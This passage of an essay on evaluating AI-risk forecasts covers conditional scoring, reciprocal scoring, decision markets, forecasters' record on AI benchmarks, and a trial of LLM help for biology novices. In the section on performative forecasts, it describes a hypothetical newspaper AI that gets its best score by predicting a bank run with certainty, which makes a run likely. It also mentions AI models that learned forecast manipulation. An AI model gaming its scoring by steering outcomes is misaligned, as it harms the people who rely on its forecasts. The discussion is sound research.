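Unscored branches also make the sample of scored forecasts small and unrepresentative. If a panel makes 100 conditional forecasts on indicators that each have a 10% chance of appearing, it should expect to score about ten of its "if yes" answers. If rapid AI progress would cause most of the indicators to appear together, the panel may score forty answers or none. A good record on the forty would show that the panel understood a world of rapid progress, but would reveal little about how well it understood a slower one. Boeken and colleagues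 distinguish forecasts that are "observationally correct", or right for the conditions that can occur, from those that are also right for the conditions that can't.

No single case can confirm that P(O|I) and P(O|not I) differ, since one of them always goes unscored.

### 245 years of waiting

Even the branch that happens may produce very little evidence. Suppose that the epidemic study's experts were right and that, now LLMs have matched the virologists, the true risk is 1.5% every year. One forecaster says 1.5% each year and another says 0.3%. Their log scores then compare as follows:

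- In a year with an epidemic, the first forecaster gains ln(0.015/0.003) ≈ 1.609 on the second.
- In a year without one, the first forecaster loses ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 0.0121.
- On average, the first forecaster gains 0.015 × 1.609 − 0.985 × 0.0121 ≈ 0.0122 a year. (The unit is the nat, used for natural logarithms.)

For an observer who starts with no preference between two forecasts, one forecast's lead in log score equals the natural logarithm of the odds in its favor after seeing the record. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a lead of ln 20, or about 3.00. A lead that grows by 0.0122 a year takes about 245 years to reach that level.

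That figure is an average, and the evidence would build up unevenly. An epidemic multiplies the odds by five, while each quiet year reduces them by about 1%. After 245 years, the odds would be 20 to 1 or higher only if at least four epidemics had occurred, and the chance of that is about 50%. If the true risk were 0.3% instead, it would take more than 400 years on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 0.3%.

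Ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence against the higher estimate, a 1.5% annual risk. Even at that risk, there would be an 86% chance of no epidemic in ten years, and seeing none would lower an undecided observer's confidence in the estimate only from 50% to 47%. The panel also forecast just one year, and AI and the defenses against its misuse will change too fast for anyone to observe 245 comparable years.

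Researchers could ask about smaller, more frequent events. If the competing forecasts were 15% and 3%, about 23 years would be enough to tell them apart. Researchers could also pool many questions, although this helps less if the answers all depend on the same few AI systems. Neither method would directly test the panel's forecasts of the catastrophe.

### Scoring the near-term indicators

The simplest substitute is to score only P(I). This produces results within a few years and identifies forecasters who are overconfident or don't follow the subject, but it cannot show whether they understand what an indicator would lead to. On Metaculus, the question series from McCaslin and colleagues runs until July 1, 2100, so forecasters could be scored on its indicators for decades before anyone can score a forecast that humanity will survive.

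A better test would use conditional questions whose condition and outcome both resolve soon, such as whether a laboratory trial will find uplift if a model reaches a certain benchmark score. Forecasters would have to reason from a capability to its consequences, which is closer to the task of estimating P(O|I). A good record on such questions would still not show that their reasoning holds for events that have never happened.

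Other checks don't require knowing the outcome. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes "silver standards", such as whether a person gives similar answers to similar questions, for cases in which nobody knows the truth. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) cites earlier research in which a group's accuracy improved when people whose estimates followed the rules of probability were given more weight. The coherence check described earlier makes this weighting easy to apply here. But the check can only detect incoherent forecasts, since one forecaster who puts the epidemic at 0.3% and another who puts it at 30% may both be coherent.

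### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed scoring forecasters against one another when their forecasts cannot be checked against reality. The organizer divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and come close to the truth do best by trying to estimate the truth themselves.

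However, she may not expect that. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero, take 100 million from a quick web search, or reach 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their own answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that if everyone knows one of the three always does the serious modeling, only the 500 million answer is stable. They also have to assume that everyone who did the modeling would reach the same number.

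The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers they would soon know. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for coming closest to the real results, another for coming closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by random draw. People who predicted the superforecasters' answers gave central estimates about as accurate as those of people who predicted the results (p = 0.40), and both groups were more accurate than the third.

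On a second measure, based on the five percentiles each person gave, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on results (p = 0.03). But this measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because it adds up the squared distances between the result and all five percentiles. A person would do best by giving the same number five times, even when uncertain.

Lehmann doubts that the experiment tested the central idea, because ordinary people were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves. The idea might work less well between equals. He reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honesty without knowing the truth and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them. In one experiment he describes, players of a simpler agreement game soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less truthful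 than people who received a flat fee. But he also reports a 2025 study of low-probability events in which scoring people against a pooled forecast improved accuracy about as much as scoring them with the Brier score.

AI risk is a hard case because the groups already know they disagree. In the conditional trees study, an expert trying to win a prize for matching the superforecasters would have had to forecast about a 0.25% risk of extinction, although the experts' own average was about 17%.

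Forecasters also have no reason to use specialist knowledge that the other team won't have. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That may hold for their example of an untranslated article, but team members are unlikely to gain a virologist's laboratory experience by searching the web.

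Karger and colleagues also tried the method on a question that nobody can answer by waiting. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated US deaths from Covid if the government immediately imposed each of 11 policies or either of two policy packages. The question was worded to cover the effect of imposing a policy, not what its adoption would reveal about the state of the epidemic. The teams' medians were fairly similar, and Karger and colleagues say that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. Agreement between teams is some evidence of careful work, but two teams that read the same sources can make the same mistake.

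*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a later design, meant to give forecasters a better target. People forecast one after another, and the market may close at random after any forecast. It then pays all but a few of them according to how close they came to the last forecast, made by the person with the most information. If they are forecasting an epidemic caused with the help of AI, much of that person's extra information might be other people's opinions.

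*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. This seems sensible, since a panel could first show its accuracy on questions that resolve, and other forecasters could then be scored on how well they predict its forecasts on questions that don't.

### Checking later changes of mind

A forecaster who says that an indicator would raise her forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% is predicting her own reaction. Researchers can check this prediction against her new forecast once the indicator appears. Such comparisons are still rare, but McCaslin and colleagues hope to make them from 2030. If her forecast rises only to 0.5%, she may have misjudged how she would react, or other news may have reassured her. Asking for her forecast shortly before and shortly after the indicator resolves would make the second explanation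 less likely.

A panel's changes to its estimates should also average out to about zero over many indicators. The forecaster in the earlier worked example started at 5%, with a 20% chance of rising to 15% and an 80% chance of falling to 2.5%. Her expected change is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0 percentage points, as it is for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If a panel's estimates keep rising as a long series of indicators resolves, its members have probably been underestimating how often bad news would arrive or how much it would raise their estimates. Researchers can detect this without waiting for a catastrophe, but they need many fairly independent indicators, because a single surprise about AI progress could push all the estimates the same way.

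These checks test whether people can predict how their own forecasts will change, not whether those forecasts are accurate. Someone who wrongly believes that AI has no effect on epidemics, and says so before and after each indicator resolves, would pass every check. People who know that a check is coming can also pass by repeating their earlier forecast.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The epidemic study's median forecast puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if LLMs enable half of non-experts to do a demanding virology task, and at 0.4% if the two safeguards are also adopted. Suppose the higher figure alarms governments into adopting both safeguards. The 1.25% forecast would then never be tested. If no epidemic follows, critics may call the forecast alarmist, and its defenders may say that it prevented one.

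Sometimes no correct forecast exists because the forecast affects the outcome. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever forecasters give a surge in Covid cases more than a 50% chance, and distancing always prevents the surge. A surge therefore never follows a high forecast and always follows a low one. The solution is to forecast the surge separately for each response. The forecasts are then 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and both are correct whatever the officials do.

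This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response named in the condition. A public forecast about AI and biological weapons might also affect what criminals attempt, and conditioning on a government's safeguards would not remove that effect.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the real one becomes:

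p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all honest, because publishing any of them makes the real probability match it. But none of them gets the best Brier score, where lower is better. Publishing 10% gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while publishing 100% raises the real probability to 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054. The AI system would therefore score best by forecasting a bank run with certainty, which would make one very likely.

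The reason is the second part of the expected Brier score, p(1 − p). A forecaster who can influence the event can reduce this part by making the event more predictable, and she may gain more from this than she loses by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For a yes-or-no event, a specially designed rule can bring the best report as close to honesty as desired if the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

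### Decision markets and the case for drawing lots

A decision-maker who commissions conditional forecasts usually intends to act on them, which itself gives the expert an incentive to mislead, as the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. In a version of their example, one option has a 50% chance of a good result and another has 25%, and the decision-maker chooses whichever the expert rates higher. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the better option, and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, which is easier to predict, and her expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody will discover the lie, because it concerns the option not taken.

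They proved that this extends beyond the Brier score. Hudson (2024) states the result in *Joint Scoring Rules*: if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single expert will reveal which option is best.

The problem also affects decision markets, in which many people trade on or revise forecasts for each possible action. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays her only for improving the forecast for the developer the manager hires. If she honestly raises A's forecast to 70% and leaves B's at 80%, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes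 B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and she can expect a profit from having improved A's forecast.

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager draw lots. Suppose he hires the favorite with 90% probability and the other developer with 10%. He then divides the expert's score by the probability of the choice he made, so a score for the less likely developer is multiplied by ten. For any developer with probability d and score s, the expected payment is d × (s/d) = s. The probability cancels out, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision, and a false forecast about either developer lowers her expected payment.

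They also prove that strict incentives for honesty require every available action to have some chance of being chosen, so some randomness is unavoidable. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the decision rule as long as they trust that it gives every action a chance.

In safety decisions, this means occasionally doing what the forecasts advise against. Suppose a government adopted the two safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics with 99% probability and rejected them with 1% probability. Using the panel's medians, this lottery would add 1% of 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk, or at least 8.5 expected deaths a year. That increase is modest on average, but if the draw rejected the safeguards, officials would have to go without protections that they expect to save at least 850 lives a year, and explain that they had done so to keep forecasters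 honest. Hudson notes that human decision-makers often can't commit to this. Forecasters who suspect that officials would ignore the draw still have the incentive to mislead them.

Making the bad draw rarer increases the organizer's maximum payout. At a probability of 1%, the organizer must multiply the scores for that action by 100, and the maximum payout grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Epidemics are also so rare that, even after rejecting the safeguards, the government would most likely see another year without one and learn almost nothing about which forecast was right. Randomization is more realistic for small, reversible choices with frequent results, such as which of two screening methods a supplier tries first.

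Other designs let the decision-maker always choose the best option. Hudson has two or more forecasters compete and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. Steering the decision toward a predictable option then benefits nobody, because it raises everyone's score equally before the subtraction. In small experiments with AI models, training them to compete in this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulation they had already learned. But the main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and experts on AI risk are far from knowing them. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) instead scores people on how well they predict separate evidence held by the decision-maker. This removes the need to choose by lot, but it requires evidence that is closely related to the outcome.

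Nearly all of these results assume that forecasters care only about their scores. Many experts on AI risk work for AI companies or campaign for regulation, so they also care what governments decide. The computer scientist Boutilier found that experts with an interest in a decision usually have an incentive to misreport. He proposes paying them an amount that offsets that interest, which is difficult unless the decision-maker knows how much each expert stands to gain or lose.

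## How well have experts predicted when indicators would be reached?

Researchers can already score many forecasts of when indicators would appear. The first large batch about AI came due in 2025, and most of those forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, as did many that panels have made since.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including questions on AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

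Over the whole set, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

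On AI, however, the two groups differed. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
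| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

No single row shows that the experts were wrong, since an event with a 25% chance happens one time in four. The four surprises in the same direction aren't four separate pieces of evidence, because they all came from the same few years of progress in language models. When comparing the groups, multiplying the ratios of their probabilities across the four results favors the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

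The same people expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

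Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

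### The virology test

In the epidemic study, most experts expected the AI capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most participants did not expect an LLM to match the best of the five teams of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

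The respondents misjudged what AI could already do, or very nearly do, when they answered. The difficulty of predicting far ahead can't easily explain an error of about five years in a forecast only a few months old. Biologists have little reason to follow test scores month by month, but the superforecasters made much the same mistake. Showing respondents the newest models' scores on the test itself would probably help more than giving them longer to think.

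### Mathematics and programming

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked about a wider range of indicators. These are some of its forecasts:

| Indicator | Survey date | Median expert | Spread | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | A quarter said 60% or less, and 23% said at least 90% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 2025 | 60% | Middle half from 30% to 81% | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |
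| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | A quarter of superforecasters said 60% or more | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | Superforecasters' median 3.5, public's 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the best score at the time of the survey as 19%. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026. The question asks for the best score so far, which can't fall, so the median forecast for 2030 is already at least 19 percentage points too low.

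The programming result looks just as bad but is weaker evidence. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, according to a note in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the experts were in effect expecting two solved problems in 2026 and five by 2030. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so the best models' combined ability grew less than the jump from one to five suggests. The forecast was still too low, because Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

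The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved one when the panel answered. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster gave AI about a 20% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by 2030. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035, and the middle half ranged from before 2030 to August 2045. That question is stricter because it requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

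OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Claude's role fits the panel's wording, "substantially assist", better than the Metaculus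 condition of independent work.

Yet the panel may score well on its earlier deadlines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland gave a "yes" for 2027 a 2% chance, and it would have needed a solution published by the end of 2025. The one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, won the prize seven years after publication.

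Alpöge released code without a conventional paper, so the two-year waiting period for the Riemann proof may not have started. If the Clay Institute takes as long as it did before, the question will resolve "no" for 2030, and a forecaster who gave 20% will score well even though the proof came four years before the deadline. That score would depend more on the Clay Institute's procedures than on how well the panel understood AI.

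### Time horizons

METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

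When the panel's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts weren't yet wrong, but the horizon had already risen by nearly as much as they predicted, with more than seven months left in the year.

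The experts' median implies one doubling every seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings and there are about 8.4 months from April 20 to the end of December. That is close to the trend from 2019 to 2025, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes as a little less than two doublings a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster rate of one doubling every four months. Extending that rate from 1.5 hours gives about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

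The panel's longer-term forecast implied slower progress than its shorter-term one. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Some may have expected progress to slow, which would make their answers consistent, but there was little sign of a slowdown during the survey period.

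Measuring the result has also become harder. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. It added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Was everybody too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated the past 18 months of progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it more than AI experts did. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also scored five of his own formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated range, and the other two were much too slow.

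Todd did find that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. For example, Mayland recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The first solution came two or three months later than that estimate, from a competitor. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. But its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

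Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so a survey with a fixed list of questions and end date is also useful. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores such a survey, in which 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, made forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
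| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

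The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This group expected unusually fast progress, since half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But those who thought so forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest of the group. The forecasts also looked only one year ahead, and FrontierMath scores rose most steeply in 2026, after the forecast period had ended.

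Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, provide another test because she chose the tasks in advance. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those odds were right, AI would be expected to do about five of the ten. In mid-August, on her website Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, writing a simple visual novel. She also counted the hardest mathematical task, a paper for a top journal, as beaten "in spirit", although AI still struggles to explain its results in writing. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

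AI had four successes by August, with four and a half months left, which suggests that Cotra's forecasts were somewhat too slow. She estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, a much smaller error than the panel's on FrontierMath. Her forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and about right in logistics and video.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) finds a large error in the opposite direction when people use benchmark trends to predict real work. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. A forecaster could therefore predict too late a date for a test result and much too early a date for the work that the test is supposed to represent.

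### Why the errors lean toward "too slow"

Part of the pattern comes from checking forecasts before their predicted dates. If a panel expects an event in 2030, an earlier arrival would show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2030 has passed. The epidemic study posed 13 capability scenarios, and people mostly discuss the one or two that arrived earlier than predicted. If the panel's dates for any of the others were too early, that won't be clear for years. Surveys in which every question resolves on the same date, like the one for 2025, don't have this bias, and their record is more mixed.

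That cannot explain the FrontierMath error, which was already certain four years before the deadline. Forecasters' reliance on base rates explains some of it. Mayland notes that the seven Millennium problems had existed for about a century on average and that people had solved one. That is one solution per 700 problem-years, which implies about a 4% chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved within five years, by any method. The panel's forecast of 20% was already five times as high, and Mayland himself forecast 40%, mainly because of Hassabis's statement. A base rate from human mathematicians is weak evidence about a new kind of problem-solver, but forecasters had no past cases of one to use instead.

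Old information also contributed to the errors. The revenue figure in the 2025 survey dated from August 2024, so respondents who multiplied it by a reasonable growth rate got an answer that was too low. Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, tripled in a year, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion. That would have removed about a fifth of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times instead of three. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel similarly showed respondents a baseline of 2% for the share of work hours in which people used generative AI, which a later version of the source put at about 4%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%.

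Percentages can also mislead forecasters. Todd says he had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. On FrontierMath, the odds rose from about 1:4 (20%) in mid-2025 to 2:3 (40%) at the end of the year. At that pace, the score would have reached roughly 80% by September 2026, far above most forecasts but still below the actual 94%. Near the top of a test, forecasts can instead be too high, because the last few problems may be unusually hard or faulty. Forecasters who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to the ceiling overestimated progress.

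Todd adds that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. This hedge was reasonable, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

### How far should forecasters correct?

The panel's forecasts of AI's importance have risen slightly. Its first and eighth surveys both asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, 8 of the century and 9 of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

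These changes are small given how large the misses were, but the question concerns AI's effect on society, which a high test score need not change much. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters have also been right so far that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The time-horizon forecasts are better evidence that the panel reacted too little, because the experts making them still expected the older, slower rate of improvement. All the experts answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

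Moving every forecast date earlier by the same proportion would be too crude. Cotra does not do this with her forecasts of extreme milestones, such as AI taking over AI research, because she chose her tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. METR's November tests support her caution. Models kept improving on tasks with answers a computer could check, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

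Forecasters who extrapolate a trend could overestimate future progress if the earlier progress was easier. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

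For indicators that a computer can score, the recent trend is a sensible starting point, and forecasters should predict results below it only if they have a specific reason. They should also assign more probability to these indicators being reached early. For indicators that depend on judgment, adoption or public opinion, past results don't justify a general shift toward earlier dates.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions doesn't show whose views of the larger risks to trust. This was true even though the experts, as a group, thought AI progress was more likely than the superforecasters did and were also more worried about AI.

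## Do indicators carry the meaning experts gave them?

An indicator can appear without meaning what people expected. The epidemic study's experts took a high score on the virology test as a sign of danger, presumably because a model that can troubleshoot experiments might help people who can't. In the summer of 2025, a few months after an LLM reached that score, researchers tested whether LLMs helped novices in a laboratory.

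### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and almost no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

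The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
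| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row represents four people with LLMs and five without. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is consistent with LLMs cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

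Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

The results on smaller steps are more favorable to LLMs, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none. Participants with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with LLMs succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the others (p = 0.025). In a statistical model that pools all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task with LLMs was 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure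 they chose in advance.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

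The medians of the other 30 forecasters, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that knowing the laboratory made people worse at predicting what would happen in it. The clearest difference was between the virologists' forecasts of the LLM group's success rate and everyone else's (40% against 20%, p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order a little more than three-quarters of the time.

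The ranking of forecasters also depends on what is being predicted. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, both with and without LLMs. But their median forecasts imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters predicted the success rates better but were no more accurate about the relative effect of LLMs.

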